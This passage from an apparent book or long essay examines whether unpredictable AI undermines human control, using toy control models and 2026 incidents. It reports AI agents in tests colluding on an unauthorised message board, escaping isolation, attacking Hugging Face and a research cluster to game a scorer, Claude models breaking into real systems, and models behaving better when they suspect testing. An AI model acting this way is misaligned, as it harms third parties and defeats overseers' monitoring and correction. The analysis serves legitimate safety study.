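*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how everyday use could contribute to a loss of control. Suppose people who work with AI produce work that expresses different values than it would have without AI. If they are also more efficient, they will outcompete people who work without it. More and more economically and culturally important work could then depart from human values, even if each person freely chose to use AI.

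In this scenario, people could see what was happening and want to stop it, but their actions would have less and less effect. A strike, for instance, puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need workers. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the loop would fail at the step of acting, and the goals of firms and governments would no longer fit the goals of the people they were supposed to serve. People can also lose control without AI gaining it. Judges might lose control of their cases, for example, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed a court, even though no AI had taken charge of the cases.

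A slow process can have a point of no return too, and people may pass it long before anything seems to go wrong. Suppose a problem has size 8 and would grow by 5 per cent a year if left alone. In the first year, people can reduce it by up to 1 unit, but this capacity falls by 5 per cent every year. They decide to hold the problem steady, which means reducing it by only 0.4 units a year. This works for 18 years, but in the 19th their capacity falls below 0.4 and the problem starts to grow.

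They could have removed the problem in 17 years by doing all they could from the start. But if they wait until the sixth year to make a full effort, they can only shrink it for a while before their capacity runs down and the problem grows again. Nothing visible changes in the sixth year, though anyone with the right numbers could have calculated the deadline at the beginning. I chose these numbers only to show the mechanism, and I assumed that nothing restores people's capacity.

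### Who would be left in charge

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, makes the main objection to this scenario in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks its convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Most people might lose their economic influence, but capital owners would keep theirs.

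Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He can imagine all humans losing power even after people had solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

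This is a strong objection to the claim that humans would lose control, because that claim is false if even a few dozen people can still direct or correct the systems, though nearly everyone else would have lost control.

The owners' position might also be less secure than it looks, because formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide the tax rates or how the money is spent. On the other hand, English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I was beheaded after fighting a civil war to keep his.

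Davidson tried to construct the most plausible version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete. Customers increasingly prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, while a shrinking minority still wants truthful advice. This version still requires AI to be somewhat misaligned, but not to seek power.

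He adds that a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover only if they respond while they still can. In the example with the shrinking capacity, people had 18 quiet years but needed to start a full effort within the first five.

### When people push back

Another objection is that the scenario leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such forecasts include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it. In these forecasts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how often people have fought over new technologies. He cites the military historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

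Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of a technological singularity could cause an abrupt change in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before a technological singularity arrived or even if it never did.

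He is right that a forecast without resistance describes only what would happen if nobody resisted. Von Foerster's population forecast similarly assumed that people would not change their behavior, but they had fewer children. Kulveit and colleagues, however, mainly worry that people will lose the means to resist effectively. Past conflicts over technology are a poor guide to that risk, because the workers in them could usually still threaten to stop working. Whether resistance succeeds may depend mostly on how early it starts.

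Resistance would also make the future harder to forecast. Jedlička expects it to make the course of AI branch, reverse or change abruptly, whereas the slide into disempowerment is smooth and comparatively easy to predict. If he is right, the future of AI is unpredictable partly because people can still change it.

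## When unpredictability does endanger control

Unpredictability threatens control when it brings surprises that people cannot correct, but not when the future of AI is hard to predict because people can still change it. To find out how large a surprise must be before people cannot correct it, we can combine the example of the helmsman steering a boat through random gusts with that of the lake where the weed doubles every week.

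### How large a surprise can be

Put the boat in a current that doubles its distance from the centre line every minute. The helmsman can move it by at most one metre a minute, and after each correction a gust moves it by up to W metres in either direction:

x(next) = 2x + u + w, with u between −1 and 1 and w between −W and W.

Without wind, the point of no return is one metre from the centre, just as it was one hectare on the lake. Suppose that gusts can move the boat up to 0.3 metres. If the boat is 0.7 metres out, the current carries it to 1.4, the helmsman brings it back to 0.4, and the worst gust returns it to 0.7. If it starts at 0.8 metres, a run of the worst gusts takes it to 0.9, 1.1 and then 1.5. In general, if the boat starts x metres out and gusts can move it up to W metres, the worst gust leaves it at 2x − 1 + W, which is no further out than x only if x is at most 1 − W. The helmsman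 can therefore be sure of holding the boat only within 1 − W metres of the centre, instead of within 1 metre.

This region disappears as soon as W exceeds 0.5, rather than shrinking steadily to nothing as W rises to 1. Even a boat on the centre line can be W metres out a minute later, and it is safe there only if W is at most 1 − W. With gusts of 0.6 metres, four in the same direction take the boat from the centre line to 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and then 2 metres. At 2 metres it is lost even if every later gust pushes it back towards the centre.

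A forecast can keep some of these boats under control. If the helmsman knows each gust a minute ahead, steering exactly against it keeps the boat on the centre line, as long as no gust exceeds one metre. With the current rudder, a boat that starts on the line therefore needs no forecast if gusts stay below half a metre, but does need one if they can reach between half a metre and a metre. A steady wind stronger than that carries the boat away however good the forecast. Doubling the rudder's strength would help as much as the forecast, since it would also raise the largest tolerable gust from half a metre to a metre. Unpredictability causes a loss of control when surprises are too large to correct, which is a quantitative version of Ashby's law of requisite variety.

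### Overseers who are too slow

Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters outside, and so has nearly two years of planning time for each minute that passes there. The boat shows why this gap matters even if we understand the prisoner's mind. Suppose the helmsman steers for only one minute in every ten. The current doubles the effect of each uncorrected gust every minute, so ten gusts can add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times the size of one, but a minute of steering can bring the boat back to the centre from at most half a metre away.

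| The helmsman steers | Largest gust the boat can survive |
|---|---|
| Every minute | 50 cm |
| Every 2nd minute | 17 cm |
| Every 3rd minute | 7 cm |
| Every 10th minute | 0.05 cm |

The wind is no harder to predict in the last row than in the first, but more can go wrong between corrections. This is the best argument that a singularity would lead to a loss of control, because faster events would both shorten forecasts and delay corrections.

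Overseers who cannot react in time can have a machine monitor the system and respond for them. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts the power in a fraction of a second with nobody present, but somebody had to decide beforehand how much current is too much. Overseers must likewise choose their responses in advance, which makes them depend more on prediction even as prediction gets harder.

Another answer is to slow the transition. In his 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge thought a very fast transition was most likely but wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer", and he hoped for one. He imagined the opposite in "a grim little story" about two states that each believe the first to build a superhuman mind will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours they take very big risks. The rivals can see the danger, but each is afraid to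 pause long enough to correct a mistake.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. This is sensible, but a pause helps only if people use it to look for faults and can find them in that time, and nobody has shown that 14 days is enough.

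### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects technologies that develop slowly too. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harmful effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies had come to depend on them. He explains that sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with others can keep a choice in place even if it was never the best one. In 1846, an Act of Parliament ended Britain's "gauge war" between railways with different track widths, and that decision shaped what the railways built afterwards. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as what data to train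 it on and which instructions it should put first, to leave similar "foundational imprints" on later systems.

The dilemma does less harm when people see the problem before the point of no return. Volunteers who first notice the weed on their lake when it covers half a hectare still have a week to spare, but at 1.5 hectares they are too late. Entrenched technologies can also change, though changing them is expensive. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before one of them became the standard.

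Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply once they knew more, rather than rely on better forecasting. This is good advice for AI as well, but harder to follow. A railway gauge is expensive to change, but a capable AI system might also try to prevent the change if the instrumental convergence thesis is right.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

Feedback corrects errors that have already happened, so it works only if someone survives them. A person who gathers wild mushrooms cannot learn by trial and error which ones are deadly. People know which to avoid because others died and the survivors remembered. If a mistake killed all of humanity, no one would be left to learn from it.

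In such cases, we have to rely on prediction where we would otherwise rely on feedback. Suppose that each of a hundred decisions carries a 1 per cent chance of permanent disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the last decision is as risky as the first, even after 99 successes. A long record of recovery from past mistakes is weak reassurance here. Jedlička notes that societies have often corrected themselves in time, but warns against survivorship bias, since only the societies that survived can draw this lesson.

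Even a crude prediction can be enough to avoid a danger. A mushroom picker who knows only that some of the mushrooms are deadly can stay safe by picking none. Uncertainty about an irreversible danger is therefore a reason to hold back, if that is possible. Vinge argued in 1993 that it was not, because every advance in automation gives such a strong economic and military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a forecast about human rivalry, and companies or governments could prove it wrong by agreeing on a limit.

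### A limit for the sake of prediction

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such an agreement on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they want the leading companies to share these limits and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

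Altman explained the purpose of the limits in a podcast released a week later. Sanders quotes him as wanting people to be able to "understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman added that things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control".

He cannot mean that people should be able to predict everything an AI system does, because by Vinge's Principle that would require keeping AI no better than people at any complicated task. Altman himself is comfortable with a good deal of uncertainty. In Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, he expects the order of coming inventions to be "very unpredictable" but says "the trend seems certain". So a limit on intelligence has to protect some coarser kind of prediction, such as whether a system will do something people cannot undo.

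Intelligence is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system's unpredictability is, because the danger also depends on what the system controls. A mediocre system can cause a disaster if it runs a power grid, and even a brilliant one has few ways to surprise anyone harmfully if it only writes proofs for a computer to check. Limiting intelligence would still help if more intelligent systems tend to produce larger surprises or hide them better, and both are plausible.

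Altman is right to define the limit relative to people, because how much unpredictability people can survive depends on how well they can correct for it. He also said that the limit need not last forever, since people will get smarter. But getting smarter helps only if it improves people's power to notice and correct mistakes. For example, a population that understood AI better but had let AI take over running its economy would be in a worse position than before.

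His case for a speed limit is stronger. He doubts that people could start full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input, and be confident that nothing would go wrong for them. He therefore wants limits on "how fast and how far" it goes. A speed limit gives overseers more chances to correct each change, which helps whether or not they can predict what the next system will be like.

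The proposed measure does not suit its purpose very well. The education writer Stephen Downes notes in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that OpenAI refers to perplexity, which measures how unsure a language model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better predictions. But perplexity measures the model's predictions of text, while Altman is concerned with people's predictions. A more direct test would be to have people forecast what a system will do in unfamiliar situations, and to stop further development when their forecasts become too poor.

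Downes thinks the proposal amounts to setting no limits. He is probably right if each company decides for itself when a limit may rise, but too harsh if an independent body decides.

### Limiting what AI can do instead

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, would put the limits elsewhere. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a system's power to affect the world as

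IKC + KC + C,

where I is its intelligence, K its relevant knowledge and C its control, meaning the actions that it has the access and permission to carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because C appears in every term, a system that can do nothing has no effect, however clever it is. A brilliant and well-informed system with little control (I = 1, K = 1, C = 0.1) scores 0.3. A stupid, half-informed one with complete control (I = 0, K = 0.5, C = 1) scores 1.5.

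These scores illustrate Luuk's view but are not evidence for it, because the formula is only a proposal. Luuk does offer some historical support, pointing out that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm when they inherited an autocratic state.

Luuk also simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas, of which only a fraction r work. An agent finds a good idea directly with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

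β + (1 − β)r.

If one idea in ten works, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds on 91 per cent of its tests and one with a β of 0.1 on 19 per cent, so the cleverer agent is 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches 9 (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds it. Slow experiments also limit progress. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent work in the physical world, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

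Finally, Luuk made some steps wait for authorisation. In the digital version, this cut the cleverer agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that such checkpoints hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately.

The simulation supports less than this suggests. Suppose one clerk needs 10 minutes for a job and another needs 86, and both must also wait 30 minutes for a signature. The wait cuts the faster clerk's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.9, but that clerk still finishes first. The simulated agents also always wait for permission, and people worry that a superintelligence might not. The ceiling of 9 follows from treating intelligence as skill in choosing from a given list of ideas. A cleverer scientist might also think of an idea that was not on the list, or design one experiment that settled twenty questions. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery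 by reasoning alone, but replies that such discoveries still need confirmation. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

A better argument for Luuk's recommendation than the simulation is that restricting what a system can do limits the damage from its unexpected actions, without anyone having to foresee them. A bank that requires a second signature on every payment above £1,000 knows roughly how much a single payment can cost it, even if it doesn't know which clerk will try to steal. Luuk proposes similar rules for AI, such as independent approvals, physical keys, and delays before important actions. Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a system's training data and prevent the system from accessing it elsewhere.

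These protections are weakest where everything is digital. Luuk gives the examples of financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud computing systems by anyone with the right credentials. In such systems, an agent might get past the safeguards and act before anybody could respond. Intelligence matters a great deal here because finding a way past a safeguard is an intellectual task. Luuk answers that the agent can succeed only if a flaw exists and it finds the flaw, gains the access to exploit it and acts before the defenders do. Each of these conditions depends on how people have built the system, so some systems may be safe, but this doesn't show that digital systems are safe in general.

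Luuk poses a dilemma for limits on intelligence. If AI improves itself very fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly, there is also time for limits on control and knowledge to work. But OpenAI's limits would apply before a company built the next system, so nobody would have to intervene in a running one. And if both kinds of limit work when improvement is slow, that is no reason to choose only one. Luuk also reports that lowering intelligence delayed progress substantially in every scenario. Restricting an AI's control makes the disturbances people must correct smaller, and limiting speed lets people make corrections more often, so a cautious developer would want to do both.

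### Control that makes the future predictable

Control can also make prediction easier. Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, the values people give the first superintelligence determine how the world ends up. Each set of values is best satisfied by some state of the world, and once events head toward that state, they will reach it, like a train on a track. To predict the distant future, one would mainly need to know what the most influential people will value when superintelligence arrives, and Bostrom thought there might be fairly few possibilities.

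Bostrom admitted that this might still leave a lot unknown. If the goal were as much pleasure as possible, for example, nobody today could work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most. A serious mistake could also give the machine values that nobody intended. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

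The hypothesis assumes that no rival is strong enough to interfere, that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they choose, and that the machine keeps them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine the last assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them competently, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

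Part of their reasoning is that computers can correct errors in what they store. Suppose three copies of a record each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a particular error between checks, and a computer restores the majority version at each check. The error survives only if at least two copies have it, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. More copies or more frequent checks can make that chance as small as anyone likes. This is feedback, and it corrects the record as steering corrects the boat's course. Someone who knows the goal can therefore predict where the system will be much later.

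Lock-in of this kind would make the far future more predictable after superintelligence than it is now. But Finnveden and his colleagues show at most that lock-in is possible, not that it will happen or whose values would prevail. A locked-in future also might not be under human control, since control includes being able to revise a goal. The people who chose the values would have had great influence, but everyone born later might have none.

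### A reason to steer

Bostrom rightly objects that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to steer, but steering requires very little ability to predict. Suppose there are two ways to build a superintelligence. Someone who has no reason to think that either is more likely to end well has no reason to prefer one. If their chances of ending well were 51 per cent and 49 per cent, the choice would matter a great deal, even though the outcome of the better option would still have 0.9997 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as a coin toss. To steer, people need to know how their actions change the chances, and they can know this even when the outcome is almost entirely uncertain.

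A helmsman who doesn't know which way the rudder works can learn by trying it. But Vinge expected no chance of control after the singularity, so in his picture people have to get the initial conditions right the first time. He conceded that people can choose those conditions, but this helps only if they can tell better ones from worse ones, and he was unsure that they could.

He did compare some of the options. In 1993 he had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, through closer links between people and computers, would prove clearly safer than building AI, but he came to doubt it. He wrote that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder. He concluded only that his proposals might give people more options. These considerations are weak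 predictions about the world after the singularity, and a person who thought that world completely unknowable could not have weighed them.

Vinge and Bostrom both think people's best chance of control comes before the threshold. People have some control even over avalanches, which Vinge uses as a comparison. Ski resort crews set them off with explosives while the slopes are empty. They cannot predict exactly how the snow will slide or stop it once it moves, but they can choose when it slides.

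### When a forecast changes the event

People who expect a singularity may act in ways that change whether it happens. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" only when the reactions are strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests or slow regulation would not qualify on their own. Altman's proposal and Amodei's waiting period are both reactions to something that has not happened yet, but neither has so far changed the course of AI that much. Landymore reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but this does not change the direction of AI either.

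According to Jedlička, a social singularity could stop AI development before it reached the technological threshold, making the forecast self-defeating. Alternatively, people might ignore the warnings, and the technological singularity would follow. If the authorities suppressed an uprising against AI, its defeat might entrench the existing order for decades. He thinks nobody can predict when such an upheaval would come or what form it would take, since revolutions have often surprised even their participants.

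The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, gave one reason for this in 1978. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, one needs a single other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, the riot stops with a single rioter. A pollster would find the two crowds almost identical and would have no warning that one was about to riot.

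However, a forecast that changes the event can still be correct. Suppose a singularity has a 90 per cent chance of happening if nobody expects it, and every 10 percentage points of publicly forecast probability provoke enough resistance to lower the real chance by 6 points. Announcing 90 per cent would lower the chance to 36 per cent, making the forecast wrong, but announcing 56 per cent would lower it to about 56 per cent, making the forecast right. These figures are invented, and a real forecaster would have to know how strongly people will react, which Jedlička thinks is very hard to foresee.

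## What AI systems have shown so far

The earlier examples were invented, but in 2026 real AI systems surprised the people responsible for them several times. In some cases people still decided what happened next, while in others they found out days or months too late. Four cases from that year show whether surprise and failed oversight occur together.

### A proof nobody could have written in advance

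On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As Popper's argument implies, nobody could have foreseen the proof's content.

In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and had written it out fully in Lean. That problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. After September, mathematicians had some reason to expect that AI would help to solve another of the seven, though not to expect any particular argument.

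Nobody needed a forecast to decide whether to accept the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day by four criteria, which it took from a post published eight days before the proof appeared:

- *The statement is the right one.* Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
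- *The files compile.* Dozens of people compiled them and got the same result.
- *The files prove that statement and not a similar one.* Two independent programs compared the two and found them identical.
- *Every step is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, which assumes ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

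Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the proof had compiled by late afternoon on the day of its release, and that one independent checker then checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdict did not depend on Claude's judgement because the checkers are ordinary programs that anybody can run without AI. They also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. Mathematicians therefore did not have to trust Alpöge or Claude.

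Rice's theorem is no obstacle to this, because checking a finished proof only means going through a finite list of steps.

People kept control of what counted as proved, and they could have rejected a faulty proof without harm because an unchecked proof has no effect. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result on a relative of the Navier–Stokes equations because Lean had not finished checking it. But people accepted the proof before they understood it, and according to the Lean community blog, work explaining its new ideas is still to come. Few other tasks have such an exact standard of success. For example, a minister who asks an AI for a pensions policy has no program to accept or reject the answer.

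### A model that stayed on the shelf

A company can also hold back a whole AI system. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI presumably did not expect this when it planned the release, but it learned of the problem while it could still withhold the model.

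OpenAI had acted on weaker knowledge in August, when it was preparing the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack. That is barely a forecast, but it was enough to justify caution, and OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

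These decisions show that a developer can stop a product, which is the easiest kind of control to exercise. A check before release does nothing about what a model does before then, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in described below was one that OpenAI never meant to release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Nobody can tell whether the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra correctly predicted how it would have behaved with the public, because it was not released.

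### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

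The timeline below comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others during training | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Their heavy activity caused an outage, and they later set up a new message board | Security staff rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed |
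| 10–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | They were still working their way into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | They gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

The main failure in OpenAI's oversight was in noticing the problem. The alert that led to the shutdown came 68 days after the first note. Some staff had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the message board existed. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate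 resembles the month-long weather "hindcasts", because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for.

The agents acted much faster than their overseers. More than 50 had joined the new message board within hours of its first message. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdowns to be automatic, with no human needed.

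KQED reports that Hugging Face, which was not responsible for the agents, detected the intrusion and ended it on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. OpenAI then isolated the model and, according to Seetharaman of Reuters, paused much of its model development for two weeks. The systems could be rebuilt, but some effects could not be undone, because the agents had obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset where anybody might have downloaded it. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the incident is closer to a deviation than to a bounded loss of control.

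### Foreseeable and unpredictable

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Yet the complaint also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented".

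All three statements can be true. Someone who leaves a bad-tempered dog beside an open gate can foresee that it may bite a passer-by, even if it has never bitten anyone and they don't know whom it will bite or when. The dog's unpredictability makes leaving the gate open worse. California needs only this less specific kind of forecast.

No court has yet ruled on the claim. OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, early signals should have led to an earlier response gives it some support. Smalley also reports the state's allegation that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but this helps the state's case only if OpenAI knew of enough of these lapses before July. A company spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every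 major AI laboratory has identified. This is a fair complaint about unequal treatment but a poor argument that nobody could have seen the danger. The earlier the other laboratories found it, the weaker that argument is, though Anthropic, at least, went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Part of the trouble was predictable in some detail. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Before the tests began, someone who had the list of unsolved tasks and suspected that stuck agents start to cheat could have said which tasks to watch, without predicting any agent's specific actions.

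The agents' motive was much harder to foresee. By the time they attacked Hugging Face, they already had a way to produce the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Knowing the goal helped less here than it did with Deep Blue. A forecaster who knew that the agents wanted a high score and how OpenAI awarded it would have expected them to hand in their answers and stop. Predicting what an agent will do from its goal also requires knowing its beliefs, including the false ones.

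Instrumental convergence was a somewhat better forecast. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and other things that were useful to the group whatever each member's task was. The thesis predicts this, but the agents were being tested on breaking into software, where gaining access is the goal, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent with an unrelated goal would seek.

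The group was also easier to predict than its members. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many recognised that this went beyond their task. A few refused, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical".

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had used an AI agent to help search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some that should have been included. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material to share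 with METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

All four happened because an outside partner had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet, according to *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and had turned off their safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do.

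Engineers often make mistakes like this, and any of them could have predicted that some test environment would have a wrong setting, but nobody predicted or noticed this one. Nobody at Anthropic directed or stopped the models during the break-ins, because nobody there knew the targets were real. The January case went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic could then notify the affected organisations. It could also add the real-time monitoring and stronger isolation that eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) describes, but these protect only later tests.

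The wrong setting only partly explains what happened, because the models also had evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged that they had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions online in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. By then this type of behaviour was no longer surprising, even if each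 instance still was.

### Whether the check comes first

If California is right that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, the four cases cover every combination of prediction and control. Nobody could foresee the content of the Riemann proof, but people still decided whether to accept it. OpenAI saw warning signs in tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld the model. OpenAI's oversight did not prevent a foreseeable kind of harm at Hugging Face. In Anthropic's tests, people neither foresaw the break-ins nor stopped them.

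People kept control when they could check an AI system or its output before it had any effect. A proof has no standing until mathematicians accept it, and a shelved model reaches no customers, so people could take their time over both. This made even a wholly unexpected proof safe. In the security tests, the agents acted on other people's computers before their overseers found out, so a fairly ordinary mistake in setting up a test caused harm.

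Four cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and they are not a fair sample because we know only about cases that somebody reported. Successful oversight rarely makes the news, and nobody can report a lapse they haven't noticed. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed one break-in in four. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often oversight fails, or how often surprise and failure coincide.

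They also involve systems short of superintelligence, in unusual conditions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The losses of control were also local and temporary. For some days in July OpenAI did not control its agents, but other people could still cut them off, and did. In the loss of control predicted for a singularity, nobody would be able to cut the systems off.

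### When a model suspects a test

Checks before release work only if a model's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards. In a November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing can understate how often it will misbehave in real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90 per cent of tests and in 5 per cent of real cases. It will then misbehave in 1.9 per cent of tests (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) and in about 9.6 per cent of real cases (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10), which is about five times as often.

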